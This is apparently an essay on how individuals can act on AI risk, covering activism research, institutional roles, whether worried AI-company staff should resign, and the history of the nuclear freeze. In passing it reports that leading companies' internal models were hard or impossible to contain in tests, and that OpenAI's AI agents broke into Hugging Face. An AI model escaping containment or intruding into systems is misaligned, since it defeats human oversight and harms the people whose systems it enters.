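Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians pay attention to how many messages they receive and to the commitment behind them, since a constituent has taken time to work out whom to write to and what to say. Activoice does most of this for the constituent, so an email that takes a minute is weaker evidence of commitment than a letter that took an hour. A politician who receives 200 similar emails may well guess that a tool helped write them. Activoice is useful mainly because many people who would never write a letter will send a quick email.

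*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) responds to doubt about impact with seven projects for people who cannot change jobs to work on AI full time. Rob Wiblin, who works for 80,000 Hours, proposed them on 25 November and advised readers to choose one and start that week. The first is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns. The list continues with speaking up on social media, where Wiblin believes automated accounts make opposition to regulation look more common than it is, and with writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives.

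Wiblin argues that each person has a modest effect but the public as a whole could have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. This will encourage readers who think the public is powerless, but not those who think the public can manage without them.

The first project is a much better answer to that reader, because a campaign can replace a marcher but not someone's sister or oldest colleague. If a person never mentions AI risk to their family, quite possibly nobody else the family trusts will. Wiblin also suggests telling people who are already worried how they can help, which is the kind of personal request that brings people into movements. The conversation takes only a few minutes, though raising human extinction at dinner may be more embarrassing than joining a march.

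### Whether light actions lead to heavier ones

Organisers hope that someone who sends an email today will come to a meeting next month. Critics fear "slacktivism", in which sending the email satisfies the person's wish to help, so they do nothing more. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found some support for both views in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014).

In one experiment, people received a poppy in support of war veterans, either to wear or in an envelope, and then had a chance to donate. Those who had shown support publicly were generally no more likely to give substantial help afterwards than those who had shown none, while those who had shown it privately helped more. The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one makes people think about their own values. If that applies to AI campaigns, an email that only an MP's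 office will read is a better first step than a post that all one's friends will see.

*All click, no action?* describes a study of 143 people, mostly students, who visited the website of a fictional campaign against domestic violence towards migrant women. They could share an article from the site on their own social media, and 36 did. A message then told a random half of the participants that this kind of sharing had a large impact on the campaign's goal, and told the rest that it had a small impact. The same message invited everyone to sign a petition, or to sign up to join a demonstration or write to an MP.

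People who had shared the article had 59% lower odds of accepting at least one of these invitations. A week later, participants marked which of 33 kinds of action they had taken since, for any cause. Sharing had not reduced activity overall. Among people who were already fairly active online and had heard that sharing had a large impact, sharers reported about 17% of the listed actions, compared with 6% for non-sharers.

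The evidence for the encouraging half of this result is weak. Only 17 people both shared the article and heard that sharing worked, and "fairly active" meant spending about 13 minutes a week on online campaigning. People also chose whether to share, so those who did may have been planning to campaign more anyway. Self-selection could also explain the discouraging half, because some people who never post about politics will happily sign a petition, and they would have made sharing look harmful.

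The evidence on the message about impact is stronger, because the researchers assigned the message at random. On average, fairly active people who had shared the article rated their belief that their own contribution would help the group at 5.0 out of 7 after the favourable message and 3.4 after the unfavourable one. So it may be worth telling people what an action achieved just after they take it. But sharing had no clear benefit for people with little experience of activism, and most of those who joined PauseAI UK in September 2026 were new. Unlike the researchers, who could invent results, an AI campaign would also need a true one to report.

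How the campaign follows up probably matters more than either psychological effect. Suppose 1,000 people are on a list and 2% of them would come to a march. If 300 send an email first and this halves their chance of marching, the campaign gains 300 emails and loses three marchers, but it also learns who is willing to act. If organisers then phone those 300 and a tenth agree to come, the march gains 30 people from a group that would otherwise have supplied six. The campaign loses most of this benefit if its email tool doesn't pass the names to someone who will call them.

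### Recruits who find nothing to do

Recruitment can also fail because newcomers arrive faster than a group can take them in. Da Rui and Fournes write that the federation had this problem, though some branches had room. That was before PauseAI UK's rush of sign-ups in September 2026, which Foot reported. Someone who suspects that the campaign doesn't need them, signs up anyway and then hears nothing for two months will take the silence as confirmation.

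Suppose 50,000 people have signed up and 20 organisers can each have a proper conversation with ten of them a week. Reaching everybody would take them 250 weeks, or nearly five years, and most people on the list would have forgotten about the campaign long before then. If every organiser also trains a new one every three months and they all stay, they would reach about 39,000 people in the first year and finish soon afterwards. If half of the new organisers drop out, the first year's total falls to about 21,000, which is still twice what the original 20 would manage alone. This is the best argument for recursive organising, but the gain depends heavily on whether the trainees stay.

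Campaigns can also sort people by how they want to help when they sign up. The form on Pull The Plug's website for the 5 December march offered options such as planning, outreach, music, film and fundraising. This is sensible only if someone reads the answers. A film editor who offers to edit films but receives only appeals for donations would probably have preferred a form that asked for just an email address.

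Humans in Control asks more of volunteers at the start. It wants people who can give time regularly and run whole programmes, especially students, parents and people in small cities or rural areas. A demanding request shows that the work is real and keeps the number of newcomers manageable. It also puts off people who would have started with an hour of leafleting and later taken on a larger role, as many of PauseAI's organisers did.

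Inventing tasks to keep volunteers busy is a poor solution, because they soon notice when nobody uses their work. Calling newcomers, however, is necessary work that grows with the number of recruits. Every newcomer needs a call from somebody who can answer questions and invite them to something nearby, and a person who joined last month can do that after an hour's practice. Recent recruits will also remember the doubts they had before joining better than an experienced organiser will.

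## Roles inside institutions and professions

An institutional role is a position in a government, company, profession or association from which a person can act on AI risk. Examples include an official who writes a health ministry's contracts for AI systems and a doctor on a medical association's ethics committee. Some of these roles involve work that very few people can do, such as drafting a government's rules on AI, whereas many could phone a list of newcomers.

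People with roles inside institutions and professions have less reason to doubt their own impact, because few others hold the same post and they work close to the people who make decisions. Their jobs also give them specific ways to help. A sympathiser who asks how to help with AI safety may get a vague answer, but a procurement official can ask whether the next contract should require the supplier to report serious failures.

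One person is more likely to change the outcome in a small group, such as a committee. Suppose 15 people will decide by majority whether AI developers must pass a safety test, and each of the other 14 is equally likely to vote either way. The fifteenth member decides the outcome if the others split seven to seven, which happens about 21% of the time. The marcher who hoped to be the 100,000th had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. Even if the test cut the risk of extinction by only one in a million, a thousandth of the imaginary treaty's reduction, the fifteenth member's vote would save about 1,700 lives in expectation, compared with 80 for the marcher.

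This example overstates how much one committee vote matters. If eight of the other members already agree, the fifteenth vote changes nothing, and whoever would otherwise hold the seat might have voted the same way. But a committee member can find out how 14 colleagues plan to vote by talking to them, while a marcher can't talk to all 99,999 other marchers.

### Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, an American activist who worked in the civil rights and anti-nuclear movements, argued in *Doing Democracy* (2001) that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Da Rui and Fournes apply these roles to AI safety.

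| Role | What people in it do | PauseAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Show that concern about the problem is normal and respectable | Science communicators such as Rob Miles; senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
| Reformer | Draft policy and brief politicians | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Change agent | Educate and organise ordinary people over the long term | PauseAI |
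| Rebel | Force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI's marches are meant to show politicians how many voters care, and that a reputation for rebellion would put ordinary people off joining. They therefore do not class it as a rebel, though most people probably would because it marches. The distinction is reasonable, but it is also convenient in an appeal for funds, since it makes PauseAI the main organisation in a role the movement cannot do without. Da Rui and Fournes accept that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb.

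The scheme is useful to recruiters because someone who hates marches may be well suited to being a reformer. It also explains why reformers need marchers. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. A politician who acts without that support takes a risk that few voters will reward.

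Moyer also warned that people can play each role badly. Rebels may alienate the public, and reformers may become so comfortable with officials that they settle for very little. The second danger matters most for institutional roles, and there is some research on how often it happens.

### Feminists in government and "tempered radicals"

The political scientist Lee Ann Banaszak interviewed about forty feminists in the American federal government for *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010). Many had joined the government before there was much of a women's movement. They knew which rules existed, which office was supposed to enforce them and who was delaying enforcement.

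Sonia Pressman Fuentes, for example, was a lawyer at the federal agency responsible for enforcing the 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work. The agency was doing little, so she urged the writer Betty Friedan to start an organisation to press it from outside. Friedan, Fuentes and others founded the National Organization for Women in 1966. A few years later Bernice Sandler, a part-time university teacher who had failed to get a permanent post, phoned the Labor Department about an executive order on federal contractors. An official there, Vincent Macaluso, told her it covered universities and helped her write the first complaint. Complaints against about 250 institutions followed and helped bring about the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education.

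Neither official could change policy alone. They contributed by telling outsiders where pressure would work, which took a few conversations. Someone who joins a regulator's AI team could do the same for a campaign, within the rules on confidentiality.

Many of Banaszak's interviewees kept radical opinions and joined protests in their own time, which also counts against the view that institutions always tame the activists inside them. But she was looking for feminist activists, so she was much less likely to find officials who had quietly given up on feminism. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because these officials were asking the government to enforce a ban that Congress had already passed, whereas officials who worry about a loss of control over AI have far less law to enforce.

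In a 1995 article, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described the dangers facing "tempered radicals", people committed both to their employer and to a cause that conflicts with the employer's culture. Colleagues may distrust them because of their cause, and fellow activists may distrust them because of their job. They learn to argue for the cause in the employer's terms, and may come to think in those terms themselves. Some decide to say nothing until they have been promoted, but by then they have had years to get used to keeping quiet.

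Meyerson and Scully recommended pursuing small wins and keeping close ties with people outside the organisation who share the cause. Their article rests on examples and reflection, so it cannot show how many tempered radicals give in. It does suggest that someone at an AI company or a ministry could check themselves by asking a friend outside, "Do I still talk about the danger as I did when I started?"

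### Scientists and doctors against the bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had little influence over it while they worked in secret. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Truman probably never saw the petition. Joseph Rotblat had left the project some months earlier, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and he is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. He had agreed not to discuss his reasons, so his departure changed nothing at the time.

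After Hiroshima, Manhattan Project scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress began considering the May–Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy and threatened scientists with long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations and then a national federation, which had about 3,000 members by early 1946. They sent people to Washington to explain nuclear physics to senators and reporters, who had few other experts to ask. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy.

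The scientists probably deserve a good share of the credit for this, although senators and the president had their own reasons to want civilian control. Most of the scientists had a larger aim, an international authority to control atomic energy, but the American plan for one stalled at the United Nations that year. A few thousand people with rare knowledge could change a bill that Congress was still writing, but they could not make the United States and the Soviet Union trust each other. AI campaigners who want a treaty face the same kind of problem, because they need rival governments to trust each other.

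In the early 1980s Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, held public meetings at which local doctors described what one nuclear bomb would do to their own city and its hospitals. The doctors understood casualties, even though they had no special knowledge of weapons. They concluded that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear war, so doctors had a duty to help prevent one. The meetings gave worried doctors a specific task that perhaps only a few dozen people in their town could do. Some doctors also refused to take part when the Pentagon asked civilian hospitals to set aside beds for casualties from a large overseas war, because they thought the plan made nuclear war look survivable.

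The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov founded an international federation of physicians' groups opposed to nuclear war in 1980. Chazov treated the Soviet leadership, which gave the federation unusual access. In 1982 American and Soviet doctors discussed the effects of nuclear war on Soviet national television, and in 1985 the federation won the Nobel Peace Prize. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that its lobbying contributed to the Soviet pause in nuclear testing that began in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev had other reasons for the pause, so it is hard to judge how much the lobbying contributed.

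Chazov had signed a public letter in 1973 denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and the federation avoided the subject of Soviet human rights so that it could keep talking to Moscow about weapons. Its leaders could defend this as the only way to work on both sides of the Cold War. People who advise AI companies give much the same defence for not criticising them, but it is a good defence only if their access to the companies achieves something.

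### Safety careers and policy fellowships

People who enter AI safety through an institution usually do so by taking a job. Research programmes such as MATS train people to study AI systems, and policy fellowships put people with technical knowledge into government. The Horizon fellowship in the United States, for example, places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A fellow in a senator's office might draft questions for a hearing or find a flaw in an amendment, and is often the only person in the office who knows how AI systems work.

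MATS planned for 120 people in its summer 2026 programme, and it has typically accepted well under a tenth of applicants. Applications have been growing much faster than the field. If both keep growing at their current rates, the number of applicants per working researcher will rise by 44% a year, doubling in about two years.

Rejecting most applicants is awkward for a movement that tells people a safety career is the best thing they can do. If one applicant in twenty gets in, the other nineteen receive a letter that seems to confirm their fear that the field doesn't need them. A well-known 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum described spending hundreds of hours on about twenty applications to organisations in that community without getting a job. The author was plainly capable and committed, and few people would have been surprised if they had given up on the cause.

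Programmes could reduce the damage with little effort. They could introduce rejected applicants to a local group, send them a list of government jobs that few people in AI safety apply for, or tell those who came close that they did. Recruiters could also stop treating paid safety work as the only serious contribution. A competition auditor or an army officer who learns a good deal about AI and stays in their job may face less competition than a new safety researcher, and so may contribute more.

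Policy fellows can also face questions about whose interests they serve. In 2023 Politico reported criticism of AI fellows in Congress whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with personal and financial ties to the AI industry. The fellows' supporters could fairly answer that Congress lacked technical staff and had no money to hire any. But a campaign that complains about company lobbyists in government should expect the same scrutiny of its own people, and its best protection is to disclose who pays them.

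### Professors, lawyers and unions

In Germany, 152 professors, about 0.3% of the country's 50,000 or so, signed a statement calling for red lines on AI, meaning limits that no developer may cross. A march of 152 people would have received little press coverage, even locally, but a professor's name carries some authority, especially if the professor works on AI, law or security.

A joint statement also makes it safer for each signer to speak. Da Rui and Fournes draw a comparison with fund managers, from Fournes's earlier career in finance. Managers who lose money alone are ruined, but they keep their clients if everyone else loses money too, so they copy one another even against their own judgement. Volunteers who work in law and risk management describe similar pressure to keep their worries about AI to themselves. A professor who signs with 151 others is in much the same position as a manager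 who loses money along with everyone else. A 153rd signature would add very little to the statement, but it might matter a great deal in a department where nobody has yet admitted to being worried.

Lawyers can bring a case, which other sympathisers cannot. The volunteers who came together after PauseAI's Brussels conference are exploring negligence claims against governments, and a handful of people could prepare one. The encouraging precedent is the climate change lawsuit that Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, brought against its government. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

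The Dutch judges could rely on a scientific consensus, accepted by the government, about how far emissions had to fall. No comparable figure exists for AI, and experts who take the danger seriously disagree greatly about its probability. A court might therefore decide that the matter belongs to parliament. A badly chosen case could also make later ones harder to win, so good lawyers are valuable to the campaign partly because they can advise it when not to sue.

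Unions can reach far more people. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won rules that stop studios from making them use AI or crediting it as a writer. National Nurses United was a partner in the Freeze AI walkout. A union representative already has a list of members, a regular meeting and the members' trust, which could take a new campaign years to acquire.

But Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry, even though the industry's leaders predict that AI will eliminate a great many jobs. Electricians' and builders' unions, for example, want more data centres because their members get work building them. The screenwriters' success also concerned how employers use AI, and unions could win such protections in every workplace without slowing the development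 of more powerful systems. A sympathiser who raises AI at a branch meeting should probably begin with a demand that fits the union's purpose, such as a nurse's right to overrule an AI system, since persuading the branch to support a treaty would take longer.

### Employees of AI companies

People who work at the leading AI companies have the most valuable role because they can see unreleased systems, they can slow or improve the work, and journalists listen to them. They also have the hardest decision, because they are helping to build the technology they worry about.

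In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November by the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer think the two companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside the companies. In tests, these models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders believe that researchers can fix this, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with the danger or would choose profit over safety.

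OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed the company, and pointed to delays in training a recent model while it improved security. Mills's sources were anonymous, so the report is good evidence that serious doubts exist but weak evidence of what share of staff hold them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a firmer figure in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, where they say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

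Staff at technology companies have sometimes forced their employers to change a decision. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then let the contract lapse. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman stepped down, and Altman returned within days. The employees did not make that threat for the sake of safety, but it shows how much power a nearly unanimous staff can have.

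Such leverage has since weakened. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with two labour organisers, attributes much of the decline to AI and argues that tech workers will find new sources of power only through disputes at work. If AI systems take over more of the research, employees' threats to withdraw their labour will become less effective each year, which gives anyone who intends to use this leverage a reason to act soon.

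### Whether worried staff should resign

The blogger Scott Alexander set off a long dispute in the autumn of 2026 with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on, and countries that take it seriously must do the same. Employees who take it seriously should also quit, whether they work on safety or on making the systems more powerful, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.

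Alexander favours a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Humanity would then depend on Plan C, in which the AI companies keep racing and the more careful ones try to make their systems safe in time. Plan C works better if those companies are full of people who understand the danger. If they resign whenever their conscience troubles them, they leave the most dangerous work to colleagues who don't see a problem.

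Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom think its work could end in catastrophe. If 50 of those 100 resign and 10% of their replacements are worried too, the same proportion as before, the worried share of researchers falls from 10% to 5.5%. Once the new staff have settled in, the research returns to its previous speed. The resignations then achieve nothing unless they change opinion outside the company or the 50 do something more useful elsewhere.

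Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied at the end of November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race. In both, people who are sure of their own good intentions hurry to build a dangerous technology before someone worse does. He appeals to a rule, learned largely from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that trusts its own intentions speeds up, they create the race they all say they fear.

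Alexander replied that this misrepresents him. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him repeating that his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He concedes that those companies might fail to agree on one.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the careful companies would use a lead to slow down. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, supports Alexander, arguing that only a company with a lead can delay when a situation looks risky. On this view, even an engineer who makes the models more powerful is doing some good, because the work gives the company time it can later use for safety. But if the company never uses that time for safety, the engineer has only brought the danger closer. Anthropic's delays for security are some evidence that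 it would slow down, though the fears that employees described to Axios are some evidence against this.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop training more powerful models, move the staff to safety and product work, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if their rivals do, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether that condition had been met. This is a fair criticism of Stop the AI Race's demand, although a company that pauses first has to interpret the same evidence when it decides whether to resume.

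The best evidence on what a resignation can achieve is Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon was a fairly ordinary research engineer, yet The Wall Street Journal covered the story and the public response was enormous. His resignation also prompted Evan Hubinger to publicly estimate the risk of extinction, which carried weight because Hubinger still ran a safety team at the company. Together they did more than either would have done alone, which supports Mowshowitz's view that leaving and staying complement each other.

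Other resignations are unlikely to have as much effect. Reporters will lose interest as more engineers leave over the same worry, except in those who know something new or leave with many others. Most people who have left AI companies over safety have said little in public, and a quiet exit today is likely to matter as little as Joseph Rotblat's exit from the Manhattan Project did in 1944. Someone who wants their resignation to have an effect should speak to a lawyer and a journalist before giving notice.

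The threat of losing money can keep people quiet after they leave an AI company. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, other former employees came forward, and OpenAI dropped the practice. Later that year 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

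Staying can also distort a person's judgement. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, which advises engineers against it, argues that companies select against research that does not help them towards superintelligence. A safety researcher may therefore spend years on work that mainly makes a product easier to sell. Friendship with staff can also soften outsiders' criticism. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complains that protesters at the company's stock market launch carried signs with in-jokes for its staff, as if they were teasing a friend. Tadepalli also quotes journalist Jasmine Sun's report that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, urged employees to stop listening to outside activists.

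*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a similar charge against a whole movement, effective altruism, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Tadepalli's own experience suggests that such ties need not prevent opposition. Most of the graduate students Tadepalli helped to organise for a strike at the University of California in 2022 liked their supervisors and worried about upsetting them. Without softening their demands, the organisers explained that the dispute was with the university, and the professors understood.

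Instead of resigning, an employee of an AI company can stay but refuse work that makes its systems more dangerous. Dismissing a respected colleague for a moral objection would look bad, so the company might prefer to negotiate. It could also give the person nothing important to do and wait for a better excuse to dismiss them. Refusal is probably most effective when several members of a team refuse the same task together, because the company cannot easily sideline all of them.

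People who work at AI companies seem to have no general duty to resign or to stay. A safety researcher who has delayed a release and could do so again has a good reason to stay. Someone whose main job is to make the models more capable has a much weaker reason, unless they have solid grounds for trusting what the company will do with its lead. People adjust their standards to their surroundings, so anyone who stays would be wise to write down now what would make them leave, and to give the list to a friend who doesn't work there.

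### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The case for staying assumes that employees can raise concerns without losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead work on the arguments and evidence that a system is safe.

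According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

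The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say they followed the working norms of the time and took no part in a leak to the press. They fear that if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, the remaining staff will have to guess what is allowed. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers also worried that the company would retreat from a recent safety commitment, but OpenAI denied that it would.

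Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about what its staff may share, and conscientious people can break them. But the dismissals would discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong may well decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators would then learn less about the systems they are supposed to check.

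The law gives limited protection to employees who raise concerns. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people within the company. It does not give the same protection to someone who goes to a journalist. Employees therefore need to know which channel they are using before they raise a concern, and a campaign that hopes to recruit them could usefully pay for an hour with an employment lawyer.

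## Visible wins and how movements report progress

A visible win is a concrete result that a movement can show to members and sympathisers as progress. Much of what people achieve inside companies and ministries stays confidential, so it does little to convince doubtful sympathisers that effort works. The treaty that most AI campaigns want is probably years away, so they need smaller wins to show in the meantime.

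The classic case for smaller results is *Small Wins* (1984), by the organisational psychologist Karl Weick. He argued that people often describe social problems on too large a scale to solve them. Calling a problem grave raises alarm, which helps people who already know exactly what to do. But alarm also narrows attention and sends people back to old habits, which makes it harder to work out an unfamiliar solution. Weick proposed picking out limited problems that people can solve completely. He defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

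When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the American Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s, he was supposed to clean up the whole environment. Instead he found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him act against cities for polluting water, and announced five lawsuits on the agency's first day. Weick thinks a small win like this attracts allies and money, and shows where the resistance is, which makes it easier to identify the next solvable problem. In his view, small wins are usually scattered rather than sequential, and nobody can plan a whole series in advance because each win changes the situation.

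Weick also gives a reason to be careful with the slogan "you can make a difference", which is that it can be stressful for people who half believe it, while those who dismiss it stay calm. People who half believe it face a task at which they might succeed or fail, and Weick thinks this uncertainty is more stressful than a hopeless task. A small win avoids this stress because people can see that their existing skills are enough.

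Weick's argument rests on examples and analogies, and the psychological law behind it comes from 1908 experiments on mice. He also assumes that people feel intensely about social problems, which he admits is a simplification. Most people who accept AI risk arguments seldom think about the danger, so his account of alarm fits exhausted activists better. For people who have given up, he offers a story about the organiser Saul Alinsky, who persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood to picket for the return of medical care for infants. Alinsky knew the authorities would grant it if anyone simply asked, and the victory energised the residents only because they didn't know this.

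### When a small win shrinks the goal

Critics worry that campaigners who keep choosing winnable goals will eventually lose interest in harder ones. Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf, who use Weick's idea of small wins to evaluate public policy, warned in 2019 against confusing these with easy wins that don't address the underlying problem.

Some of Weick's own examples support the critics. He observed that American feminists had more success in removing sexist words from English than in passing the Equal Rights Amendment, which expired in 1982, three states short of ratification. Someone who counted only victories might have concluded that the movement should focus on changing language instead of the Constitution. Weick also cites a study of five DuPont rayon factories, where minor improvements accounted for most of the savings from new techniques. But useful minor improvements had almost stopped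 10 to 15 years after a major change, so the small wins apparently depended on an occasional large one.

In a 2019 experiment, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. When the researchers explained how little the default would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people liked the default as much as before. This suggests that support had fallen because people overestimated the default. The experiment tested a choice between policies, not the celebration of a victory, but campaigns could easily give a similar explanation when they report a win.

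AI raises a further difficulty because partial success may achieve very little. Cleaning one river does some good even if the next one stays polluted, but if ten countries ban superintelligence and an eleventh builds it, the ten bans protect nobody unless they delayed the eleventh or helped to bring it into a treaty. A small win on AI therefore matters most when it makes a later step easier, as a law giving inspectors access to data centres would.

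### What has been done and what remains

In a 2008 paper, Minjung Koo and Ayelet Fishbach tested two ways of describing the same progress. They worked with a South Korean charity that had raised about half of its target for African children orphaned by AIDS. Some letters emphasised the half already raised, and others the half still missing. Regular donors responded better to letters about the missing half, while people who had never given responded better to letters about the half already raised.

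Koo and Fishbach attribute the difference to what each group wanted to know. People without a commitment want to know whether the goal is worthwhile and within reach, and other people's gifts suggest that it is. Regular donors have already decided that, so they want to know whether anything is left for them to do. These two questions closely match the doubts that a campaign can't win and that it doesn't need one more person. But the result may not carry over to marches, because the people on the charity's list had at least shown interest before, and giving money takes only a few minutes.

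Cynthia Cryder, George Loewenstein and Howard Seltman (2013) found that people help more readily as an appeal nears its target. On Kiva, a website where many people jointly fund small loans, money came in faster as a loan approached the full amount. Their experiments indicated that people who gave near the end felt they had more personal impact and found giving more satisfying.

That feeling is partly an illusion because, as with Kagan's chickens, the last contribution to an exactly funded loan is no more decisive than the first. A late giver can be more confident that the money won't be wasted, but also more confident that somebody else would have given it. Still, the finding is discouraging for the pledge to march in Washington, which was far short of its target in May 2026.

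People even respond to progress that isn't real. In a 2006 study, Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze gave car wash customers loyalty cards. Some cards had eight spaces to stamp, while others had ten with two already stamped. Both required eight more visits, but 34% of customers completed the card with the head start and only 19% completed the other. A campaign would do better to choose a target that triggers something, such as the signatures needed for a parliamentary debate, than to copy this trick by inventing a target just above its current total, because a sympathiser may well ask what happens when the campaign reaches it.

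### After a success or a failure

Nicole Tausch and Julia Becker (2013) surveyed about a hundred German students before and after protests against tuition fees that had brought one success and one failure. Pride in the success made students more confident in their group, and this confidence was associated with greater willingness to protest again. Anger at the failure was also associated with greater willingness, so defeat doesn't necessarily demobilise people, at least if they are angry about it. However, the sample was small, and the study measured intentions rather than actual protest. Winnifred Louis and colleagues argued in 2020 that failure tends to split a movement, because some supporters leave while others try harder or turn to new tactics. An average over both groups could then show no effect even though the movement had changed a great deal.

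People may stop participating after a success if they think the matter is settled. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 people at American anti-war demonstrations between 2007 and 2009. Democrats largely stopped coming once their party had won Congress and then the presidency, although American troops were still in Iraq and Barack Obama sent more to Afghanistan. Many of them had presumably been protesting against George W. Bush as much as against the wars.

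A treaty can have the same effect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States then carried out more tests underground than it had in total before the treaty. But radioactive fallout was no longer getting into children's milk, and the movement against the bomb faded for more than a decade. The Vietnam War also drew activists away. A law requiring safety tests for AI could have a similar effect, since many sympathisers would reasonably assume that somebody was now dealing with the problem.

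### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze shows the strength and limits of small wins. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal fit on a postcard, and people could defend it without technical knowledge.

Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts that November. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including many that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. In March 1982 about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. These meetings gave an ordinary person a better chance of being decisive than almost any other political act about nuclear weapons. A town meeting may have only a hundred or two hundred people in the hall, so a resident who spoke well or brought six neighbours could plausibly change the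 result.

The Vermont votes mattered because reporters and politicians noticed them, even though a town has no power over missiles. Eight days after the meetings, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. They had other reasons to act and could hardly have prepared it in a week, but the votes showed them that support wasn't confined to big cities and universities. The campaign peaked that year, with an enormous rally in New York in June and ballots in ten states, all of which voted in favour except Arizona.

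| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballots in western Massachusetts | Won in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | About 160 in favour |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Lost by 204 to 202 |
| September and November 1982 | Ballots in ten states | Won in nine |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Won by 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate | Lost by 58 to 40 |

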